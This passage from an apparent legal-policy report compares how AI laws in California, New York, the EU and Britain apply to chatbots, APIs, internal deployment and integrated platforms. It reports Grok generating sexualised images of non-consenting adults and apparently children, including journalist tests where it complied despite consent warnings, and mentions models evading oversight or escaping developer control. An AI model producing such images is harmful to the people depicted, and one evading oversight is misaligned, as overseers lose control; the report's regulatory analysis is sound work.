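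Idaho's and Nebraska's laws start on 1 July 2027, according to a list of state laws from WashU Law. Tennessee's rule is narrower. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that since July 2026 the state has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. A company can follow this rule without knowing its users' ages, but the rule wouldn't help a teenager whose chatbot claims only to be a friend.

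### The API supplier and the app

Take a large developer that has no chatbot of its own and sells a frontier model only through an API. The homework app, which uses the model without fine-tuning it, has become friendly enough to count as a companion. Their duties in California would be:

| Type of law | Developer that only supplies the API | Homework app |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer law (SB 53) | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | None |
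| Companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Probably none | Disclosures, suicide protocol, protections for minors, annual reports |

The developer probably isn't an operator under SB 243, because it supplies a model to the company that makes the chatbot available to the public. This is less certain if the developer also hosts the finished chatbot, with its personality and memory, and the customer adds little more than a brand name, because both companies might then be making the platform available. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that SB 243 doesn't apply only to chatbot developers.

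It makes sense for the app company to run the suicide protocol, but the protocol depends on how the model responds to distress. Kirgis and colleagues found with ChatGPT-4o that these responses can differ greatly between the API and the developer's own chatbot. SB 243 doesn't require the developer to tell customers about such differences, and SB 53 doesn't require its transparency report to mention them. In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act at least requires a developer to explain its model's capabilities and limits to downstream providers.

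The developer may also lack information about an incident. Hochul accepted, in a memo on signing the original RAISE Act, that a developer might know little about an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated company had modified, and that its report could describe these limits. The memo is quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act doesn't repeat this, but its 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has happened. An app company has no duty to tell the developer or the state about an incident, although both states let any member of the public report a critical safety incident.

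### Google as an alleged component supplier

Ordinary liability law can apply to a supplier that a chatbot law does not cover. The best-known attempt to use it this way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed conversational AI at Google before leaving to start the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing infrastructure to the product.

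Google argued that it had not made or run the app. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, including product liability claims against Google. A company that makes a component can be liable for a defective final product if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed against Google on this basis, and allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. At this stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order did not establish that Google had done any of this.

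No court decided whether it had. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had brought similar cases in other states. They did not publish the terms.

The order is a weak precedent for suing an ordinary API supplier. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of companies, and never sees their product designs, has not obviously participated in designing any of those products. A claim would be stronger against a developer whose engineers fine-tuned the model for a companion app or helped to design its characters. A plaintiff could also argue that the model itself was defective, for instance because it readily encouraged self-harm regardless of its instructions. SB 243 leaves room for such claims, because its duties and remedies add to those under other laws.

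### Internal use in California and New York

A developer can also use a model only inside its own company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this can be riskier than a public release. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse requests, and may let them change the company's code or start training runs, all without outsiders seeing it. The practice is already widespread. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said by early 2026 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

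Internal use doesn't trigger a transparency report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a model isn't deployed until a third party receives it. But both laws require large developers' frameworks to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, these developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the developer needs the state office's agreement.

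Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these and similar rules, one of which is scope. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they review risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

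Another gap is that a company can change an internal model every day, while a public product usually has versions that a regulator can compare. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, although the company regarded each change as too small to disclose. The next quarterly summary may describe the result, but only if the company has assessed the model again.

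The remaining gap is that the states receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and can't check them independently. New York's register will list developers, but not the models they use internally. California partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers among employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous reporting process. New York removed its own whistleblower protections when it amended the RAISE Act, which seems a mistake because only insiders can observe internal use.

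Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead depend on how an internal model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well, but regulators would need the company to describe the use honestly. A limit on the total computation used to run the model would be easier to verify but might cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. More detailed reports would help with either approach, if the state could protect trade secrets.

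### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act doesn't explicitly say whether it covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the competing readings. The strongest textual argument for coverage starts with the Act's application to providers that put an AI system into service. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its Dublin staff a coding assistant built on an unreleased model appears to do that. The Act also covers deployers located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU.

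These provisions cover the system, but the more demanding safety duties apply to the model, and Article 2 mentions GPAI models only when a provider places them on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside a company.

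That conclusion is too confident, because the same recital exempts some purely internal processes. A developer could argue that a research assistant for its own staff is neither essential to a product for others nor a threat to anyone's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and an unreleased frontier model would normally count as one. This favours applying the duties to it, but recitals can't extend the Act beyond its articles.

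Two research exemptions are also relevant. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo, like Kwon and Casper, would limit this to genuine scientific projects, such as a model built to study deception. A model that helps develop the company's next commercial product would not qualify. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. A developer might describe months of internal use as testing, but Pistillo would end the exemption when employees start using the system for real work. That is the better reading, because otherwise a company could keep the exemption indefinitely by never releasing the model.

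Location is a more serious obstacle. An American developer that uses a model only at its California offices is not using it "in the Union", and it may be hard to show that the model's output is used there. It is unclear whether software the model wrote would count as its output when Europeans later use it. If so, the Act would cover a great deal of internal work around the world. If not, a developer could keep its most capable model outside the Act by using it only in the United States.

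The uncertainty matters less for a model that the developer later releases in the EU, because a signatory's duties under the Code of Practice begin before release. But the detailed report on the model is not due until release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Under the Code, the AI Office could have only the developer's general safety framework to rely on during a period like that.

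## January 2026: Grok on a social network, in its own app and through an API

Grok is a family of AI models from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which acquired the social network X in 2025. By January 2026, people could tag Grok's account in a post on X and get a public reply, chat with it privately inside X, or use a separate Grok app and website. Other companies could send requests to xAI's models through an API.

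That winter, people used Grok to alter photographs of strangers so that they appeared undressed. Both xAI's restrictions and the powers of the authorities that tried to intervene differed by channel.

### The pictures and the restrictions

In late December 2025, X let users alter almost any photograph on the network by giving Grok a short instruction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures in which Grok undressed children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes showed them suffering physical harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised pictures on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

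Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum and describes all of these pictures as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The number is better treated as a rough estimate, because CCDH examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted and scaled up the result. The figure for children is based on about a hundred pictures, so sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. Some of the pictures may also not be CSAM, since a picture can sexualise a child without meeting the legal definition.

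X restricted Grok twice that month. On 9 January it limited picture generation by the public Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also said it would block such pictures in Grok on X in countries where they were illegal. Neither announcement mentioned the API, where protection against such pictures would have depended on the model's refusals, any checks xAI ran on API traffic and any filters added by the company using the API.

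The changes had less effect away from the public account. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, reports that they did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant. AI Forensics could still get Grok's website to produce realistic nudity that the version on X refused to produce. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other clothed to the Grok chatbot, often with a warning that the person pictured had not consented. It produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

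The CCDH and Reuters figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the restrictions. CCDH counted what Grok posted publicly on X, while Reuters measured how often a persistent user succeeded in a private chat. The success rate in Reuters' tests fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, a drop of that size could easily be chance. The tests do show that xAI had not reliably built the new limits into the model itself, since the website and the chatbot would otherwise have refused as well.

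xAI may have had few people to do that work. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. A lawsuit against xAI also alleges that the company left out standard safeguards.

### The Commission's case against X

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA. X was already a VLOP, and its DSA duty to assess and reduce systemic risks extended to the features inside it, so the Commission did not first have to decide whether Grok was a platform, a search engine or neither. X's Grok features had grown steadily. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X had used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts.

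According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is investigating two main issues. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The second is whether X carried out a separate risk assessment before launching functions with a critical impact on its risks, and sent the Commission the report.

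The second part should be easier to prove because it depends mostly on whether a document exists and when X wrote it. The Commission would not need to show how many pictures Grok made or which filter might have stopped them.

The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that this investigation now covers X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. The proceedings therefore concern Grok both as an image generator and as part of the system that decides which posts people see, so Grok may affect people who have never prompted it.

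X's risk reports are likely to be important evidence. Vergnolle read the three annual reports X had produced and found none of them assessed Grok as a risk. One called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as low-risk because X considered its controls adequate. The reports discussed protecting minors mainly in terms of age checks and controls on children's access to the platform, which do not protect a child whose photograph somebody else uploads.

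Vergnolle argues that X could not have left Grok out of its assessment under Article 34 of the DSA on the ground that it was a separate product. Each of Grok's three variants, the argument goes, is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also requires a company to assess. This is convincing for the public account and the assistant inside X, but less so for the separate app, which people can use without visiting X.

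The DSA can still apply to some of what the app produces. If someone makes a picture in the app and posts it on X, X has to deal with its spread, as it would with a picture from any other tool. But if they send it to classmates in a private message on another service, X's duties don't cover it. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the DSA can only require a platform or search engine to run its own service properly, so it works for AI tools built into such services but not for tools outside its scope.

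The Commission could in theory designate the Grok app separately if it found that the app was a platform or a search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the estimate of 83.5 million users is worldwide, more than half of them would have to be in the EU to meet that threshold. So xAI could move much of the image generation outside the DSA's strictest tier by removing the tool from X and leaving it in the app. This would be regulatory arbitrage if little else about the tool changed.

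The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote of hoping that it would use the case to define "related system" and stop platforms from leaving out integrated services at will. The DSA sets no deadline for such proceedings, and the earlier case that ended in a €120 million fine for X took two years. X is challenging that fine in the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the challenge. The Commission can expect similar resistance if it fines X over Grok.

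### What the AI Act now prohibits

A case against X could do little about the many small websites that exist to undress people in photographs. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Manipulated pictures of eight of the women were online at the time. Pages about another 22 members placed their biography or portrait beside links to tools for making such pictures. Most of this material was on small sites, often outside Europe, to which the DSA's strongest duties don't apply.

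Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews that people had perceived a "lacuna in the law" and saw the Digital Omnibus on AI as a chance to fill it. The Parliament approved the Omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The Omnibus's additions to Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since 2 December 2026.

They prohibit two kinds of AI system. The first makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to the material being made. The second makes CSAM. This ban applies even if the person is not identifiable, and it also covers wholly synthetic material, as INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains.

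A provider breaks either ban if it supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. That takes care of the undressing websites, at least on paper. For a general tool such as Grok, which has other purposes, the test has more steps:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
2. A user can get that output without significant technical modification.
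3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's Omnibus explains the last step. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. Examples include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse.

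Grok as it stood in early January would probably have failed this test. Users could produce the pictures with ordinary instructions, and the many public examples made more of them foreseeable. Limiting the tool to subscribers would not have been enough, because subscribers could still make the pictures. A filter that worked only on X would not have been enough either, because the ban also requires adequate safeguards in the app.

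But the ban does not cover all the pictures involved in the scandal. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. A tool that only puts women in bikinis, as many people had asked Grok to do, is therefore outside the ban. X's own restriction of 14 January was stricter on this point. The definition of CSAM, which comes from a 2011 directive, also centres on sexual organs and sexually explicit conduct, so it would not necessarily cover a picture of a child in a bikini.

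A broader ban, covering every revealing picture, would have caused difficulties for some of the uses that Recital 12 leaves room for, which include medical simulations, virtual fitting rooms and cartoons. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), writing for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch in *Addition to the AI Act*, had welcomed the ban but urged lawmakers to keep it from affecting legitimate uses.

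### Web interfaces, APIs and open releases

Under the recital, what is expected of a provider depends on how much control it keeps. A provider that keeps effective control of its system, for instance through a platform or web interface, could also be expected to monitor misuse and offer ways to report it, within the limits of privacy law. When users get around the safeguards, every provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

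The difference is easy to justify, because xAI can add a filter to its website at any time, while a developer that has published a model's weights can't add one to the copies on other people's computers. The developer usually doesn't know who has those copies, and it can take most precautions, such as removing sexual images from the training data, only before release.

This gives an open developer lighter duties after release, but the decision whether to release may be no easier. If somebody can undo the model's refusals with a simple prompt, the system fails the second step of the test and the developer needs better safeguards. If removing the refusals takes a short round of fine-tuning, the result depends on whether that counts as a "significant technical modification". The Commission's one-third threshold for fine-tuned models does not help here, because it determines who becomes a model's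 provider.

It is also unclear whether published weights count as an AI system. Article 5 prohibits certain AI systems, and weights without an interface are a model. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 5, and recital 12 would hardly mention open releases if none could fall under the ban. A developer that publishes only weights can still argue that the first AI system appears when somebody else builds an app on them. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

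The same difficulty arises with APIs, which Recital 12 doesn't mention. Suppose the homework app adds a picture editor that calls another company's image model. As the editor's provider, the app company needs adequate safeguards. It can filter prompts and pictures or choose another supplier, but it can't clean the training data or teach the model to refuse. The model's developer could argue that it supplied only a model, but that would be less persuasive if the developer hosted a finished editing tool, with its own instructions and filters, and the app only displayed the result.

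The rule for users is also narrow. The new paragraph 1a of Article 5 prohibits use only where a deployer, and so a professional user, sets out to make the forbidden material, which excludes accidental output. Stanciuc describes the ban more broadly, as covering anyone who uses an app for this purpose. Under the text of the paragraph, a blackmailer running a business might be covered, but a pupil who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph probably would not be, and the case would fall to national criminal law.

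The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for an undertaking, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the AI Office will enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers must already comply before the official interpretation is final.

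On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop undressing apps from spreading through their services. Using the two laws together is sensible, because the maker of such an app may be anonymous and abroad, while the app store has a known operator in the EU. It will take time to work. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites.

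### Britain and the chatbot outside the Online Safety Act

Britain faced the same problem under its Online Safety Act, which covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 because people were sharing pictures made by Grok there.

The separate Grok service was harder to regulate. A chatbot can fall outside the Act if it talks to one user at a time, doesn't search several websites and can't produce pornography. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate service. It instead considered whether xAI had broken the rules that keep children away from pornography, although the complaint was about pictures of non-consenting adults.

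In February the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Shultz and colleagues report that new British rules require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours, and that the DSA has no fixed deadline. A removal deadline helps only after somebody has published a picture, so it does not stop a chatbot from making one in private.

### What tests across channels can measure

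The tests of Grok compared channels only loosely, since nobody ran the same prompts through X, the app and the API on the same day. Wang and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues compared chat interfaces with APIs more directly. The API did better on accuracy, but the chat interface did better on referrals to outside help. A developer could therefore cite an accuracy test to show that its API is as good as its chatbot, even though the two respond very differently to someone in distress.

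A regulator cannot tell from either result which layer caused the difference. An outside auditor sees only the prompt and the answer. The company may have used different weights, different hidden instructions or an extra filter, and it can change any of them overnight. To separate these causes, the auditor would need the developer to confirm the model version and then switch the layers on and off one at a time. In a search product, the retrieved pages can also change the answer, even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

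AI Forensics was able to learn more about Copilot in 2024 because the stock refusal was visible in the web page's code, where a filter on the company's servers would not appear.

The law also limits testing for sexual images. Reuters' reporters could use photographs of themselves, but nobody can test for CSAM that way. The new ban allows "red-teaming" to check whether a system complies, as long as national law provides a defence. An outside researcher in a country without a clear defence would risk prosecution.

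Researchers' access to data also depends on the channel. Approved researchers can use Article 40 of the DSA to request data from X, including data about the risks of Grok's functions there. They have no such right for the separate Grok app, because the Commission has not designated it. They also have no such right for an app company that uses xAI's API.

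## 2024 to July 2026: a model inside a designated service, and who supervises it

When a company builds a frontier model into a service such as X or Google Search, the DSA and the AI Act both apply. The company that runs the service must assess the service's systemic risks, and the developer must assess the model's. A company that both runs the service and develops the model may have to examine much the same product twice and answer to two teams in the Commission. EU lawmakers have addressed this overlap with a recital in the original AI Act and a new division of supervisory powers in July 2026.

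### The presumption in recital 118

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI models and systems inside a VLOP or VLOSE are already subject to the DSA's risk-management rules. The AI Act's "corresponding obligations" should therefore "be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 118*).

The presumption appears only in a recital, not in any article of the AI Act. Courts can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but not to set aside a clear one, and Article 55 makes no exception for models inside designated services. Google therefore probably cannot put a frontier model in Search, assess Search under the DSA and treat its main safety duties under the AI Act as done. The most a developer can probably expect is that the AI Office will accept a good DSA assessment as evidence,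 which would save the developer from repeating the work.

The word "corresponding" narrows the presumption further, because many AI Act duties have no counterpart in the DSA:

| AI Act duty | Closest DSA duty | Could recital 118 affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Yes, this is the clearest match |
| Evaluate the model, including by red-teaming (Article 55) | Testing algorithms, as one possible measure (Article 35) | Perhaps in part |
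| Report serious incidents and protect the model against theft (Article 55) | No close match | Probably not |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) | None | No |
| Mark artificial output (Article 50) | Labels, as one possible measure (Article 35) | Probably not, because Article 50 makes marking compulsory |

The recital also doesn't specify whose duties are presumed fulfilled. When Microsoft puts an OpenAI model in Bing, Microsoft must carry out the DSA assessment and OpenAI must meet the Article 55 duties. It would be odd if Microsoft's assessment fulfilled OpenAI's duties, since Microsoft may know little about how OpenAI trained the model.

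The presumption applies only "to the extent" that the model is inside the designated service. A developer that also sells the model through an API must still do the full assessment for that channel. The presumption would therefore mainly benefit a developer that kept its model entirely inside its own search engine or social network.

The exception is partly circular, because it applies only after somebody has identified a risk in the model, and the usual way to do that is the evaluation that Article 55 requires. If the presumption covered the evaluation too, the developer would have no duty to look for the risks that defeat the presumption. The recital is therefore better read as leaving the duty to evaluate in place.

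### Two meanings of systemic risk

The presumption makes sense only if a DSA assessment covers most of the risks the AI Act addresses. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh compare the two laws in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026) and doubt that a DSA assessment does.

The DSA and the AI Act both address how widely harm can spread. The DSA covers what Hacker and colleagues call "horizontal" spread among the users of a service, as when a fake picture of a politician goes viral on X, while the AI Act covers "vertical" spread from a model into the products that companies build on it. A flaw in one model could appear in a chatbot, a bank's help desk and a homework app at the same time, even if none of them has many users.

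The laws also differ on which harms count. The DSA covers harm to people's rights and well-being however advanced the technology behind it is. The AI Act covers such harm only if the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of that word:

- The *kind* of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
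- The *level* of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if a frontier model gave an attacker much more of it than an older model could.
- The risk comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models have it as well.

They would prefer the broad reading at the end of the list, but conclude that the reading about the level of risk is correct. The Act measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computation, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

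Whether rules on systemic risk cover hallucinations can depend on where the model is used. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. If better models make fewer mistakes, the risk is hardly specific to them, although their mistakes may be more convincing. Under the DSA, a search engine must consider false answers that could distort an election or damage someone's reputation, whichever model produced them. The same false answers in the homework app might fall under neither law's rules on systemic risk.

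The AI Act also requires a significant impact on the EU market, which the DSA does not. Hacker and colleagues want to drop this requirement, or at least to interpret "market" broadly enough to include the fundamental rights on which the market rests. They also object that a model could lose its top-tier status when better ones appear, even if people use it as much as before. The fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP makes this less likely, because a model above it is still presumed to belong in the top tier.

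There is also a mismatch in the other direction. A DSA assessment starts from the design, functioning and use of a service, so it would not naturally include the theft of a model's weights or a model that escapes its developer's control during testing. Of the four risks that the Code of Practice requires providers to assess, a DSA assessment fits harmful manipulation best and loss of control worst.

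Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis", in which a company would examine how AI changes the risks of its platform, how the platform changes the risks of the model, and which new risks arise only from combining them. For Bing, this would mean asking how AI answers affect the information people find, and what happens when a model error reaches millions of them. The laws already require some of this, since Article 34 covers a service's algorithms and the Code directs signatories to consider the products around a model. Recital 118 was meant to reduce companies' work, but looking for risks that arise only from the combination would add to it.

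### One supervisor for the model and the product

The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed who enforces the rules. The Commission already had sole responsibility for the duties on GPAI models. In the new Article 75, the European Parliament and Council also made the AI Office the only supervisor, for AI Act purposes, of two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a GPAI model, if the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the system and the model
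- systems that are themselves a VLOP or VLOSE, or are integrated into one.

An undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies in the same group. Without this word, a group could have argued that its chatbot was outside the AI Office's remit because different subsidiaries had developed the model and the chatbot.

National authorities still supervise some systems that would otherwise belong to the first group. They supervise systems related to products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Article 75 makes no such exceptions for systems inside designated services.

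The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking. A law firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT therefore answers to a national authority, while OpenAI answers to the AI Office. For the channels, the result is:

| Product | Supervisor of the model duties | Supervisor of the product's AI Act duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office |
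| Designated search engine, whoever made its model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Homework app that uses the model through an API | AI Office | National authority |
| The same app after the developer buys the app company | AI Office | AI Office |

This fills part of the gap that the Grok affair exposed. Because X and xAI belong to one group, the AI Office can enforce the new ban on sexual deepfakes against Grok both on X and in its separate app. The Commission's DSA case against X doesn't cover the separate app.

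But the supervisor can change even when the product barely does. If Microsoft runs Copilot on an OpenAI model, and the two companies are separate undertakings, the AI Office supervises Copilot inside Bing while national authorities supervise a stand-alone Copilot app. If Microsoft replaced OpenAI's model in the app with one of its own, the AI Office would supervise the app too. The duties stay the same, so a company would gain from changing supervisors only if the new one were more lenient or slower. That is a weak reason to change a model, but it might influence a company that was already undecided.

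### What the AI Office can do about a product

Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over these systems. The Office can ask for information by a "simple request", which a company may decline, or by a decision, which is binding. Either way, any answer must be correct. The Office can also order a company to preserve documents, give access to a system and explain it. Its officials can enter and seal business premises only in the EU, so they could search a developer's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco.

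If the AI Office suspects a breach, it can open an investigation. The company can then offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise, it must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that there was a breach. It can order changes, impose the Act's ordinary fines and add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. The AI Office must publish its decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

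Providers of high-risk systems in either group must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines.

### The DSA assessment comes first

Although the AI Office became the only AI Act supervisor, a designated service still has its DSA duties, which other Commission officials enforce. Recital 32 of the Omnibus therefore suggests that review of AI systems that are, or are part of, such a service start with the DSA's risk assessment, the company's measures against the risks, and the outside audit, which it calls the "first point of entry". The officials who review these may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for instance on whether the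 AI Act prohibits a feature.

The AI Office can still investigate and punish a breach of the AI Act afterwards. Recital 32 thus sets the order in which the authorities act, and doesn't repeat recital 118's presumption that the company has complied. Hacker and colleagues criticised the same DSA-first approach in the Commission's original proposal, arguing that it can work only if the DSA assessment takes full account of how the AI and the platform affect each other. This objection is serious because X's reports had left Grok out altogether.

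The order of review could also cause delay, because DSA officials may spend months on a company's report before the AI Office looks at the same feature. The recital does not require the AI Office to wait if it sees a breach, but the two teams would have to agree on who acts.

The rule on sharing information could be a greater obstacle. Under recital 32, the authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". Suppose an auditor tells the DSA officials that a search engine's AI summaries often give teenagers dangerous medical advice. The officials may exchange views with the AI Office, but the AI Office can't use the auditor's confidential evidence against the company unless the company agrees.

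The rule is meant to ensure that a company answering a question knows how an authority may use the answer, especially if it could lead to a fine. The AI Office can request the same documents and read whatever the company has published, so problems probably won't stay hidden permanently. But the rule slows enforcement, and the AI Office may not know which documents to request.

The binding text is stricter about information going from the AI Office to the DSA officials. Under Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects with its new powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, and the paragraph contains no exception for consent. It is unclear whether a company's agreement would let the DSA officials use it. For information going in the other direction, the Omnibus contains only the recital.

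Recital 32 also says the authorities should respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence, and keep total fines proportionate. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face up to €600 million under the DSA and, for most breaches of the AI Act, up to €300 million more. Failing to assess a feature's risks and supplying a prohibited AI system would probably count as separate offences, even if both concerned the same feature.

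### The case for one supervisor and the objections

In recitals 31 and 32, the European Parliament and Council cite coherence, clarity and effectiveness, along with the reach of these systems and their potential to harm society. A single authority also makes practical sense. When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the fault may lie in the model, the instructions or a filter, and an authority that can examine all three is more likely to find it. Otherwise, authorities in 27 countries would examine the same chatbot, possibly with different results.

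Many of those authorities were also not ready. Each country had to name a "single contact point" by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission who theirs was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. This matters for the homework app, which remains under national supervision.

The most obvious objection is that the AI Office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) counts 40 people working on AI safety in the whole office. They must supervise the most advanced models in the world, and the office now supervises many of the most popular products as well. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources"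 for the AI Office but leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged, so it guarantees no money. The AI Office can recover its costs from a company that breaks the rules, but only after doing the work.

Central supervision also moves decisions further from the people they affect. If a chatbot repeatedly gave bad advice in Estonian, the Estonian authority might notice first, but it could only send a reasoned request to Brussels and wait. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, it may also find acting against an American developer harder than an independent agency would while the Commission is negotiating with Washington.

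These arguments support more staff and faster replies to national authorities. They give less support to a return to national supervision, because most national authorities could not test a frontier model either.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could deal with model providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks and restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine for breaching the model rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers the practical details. These include the technical means of access to a model, the choice of independent experts and the company's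 right to respond, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

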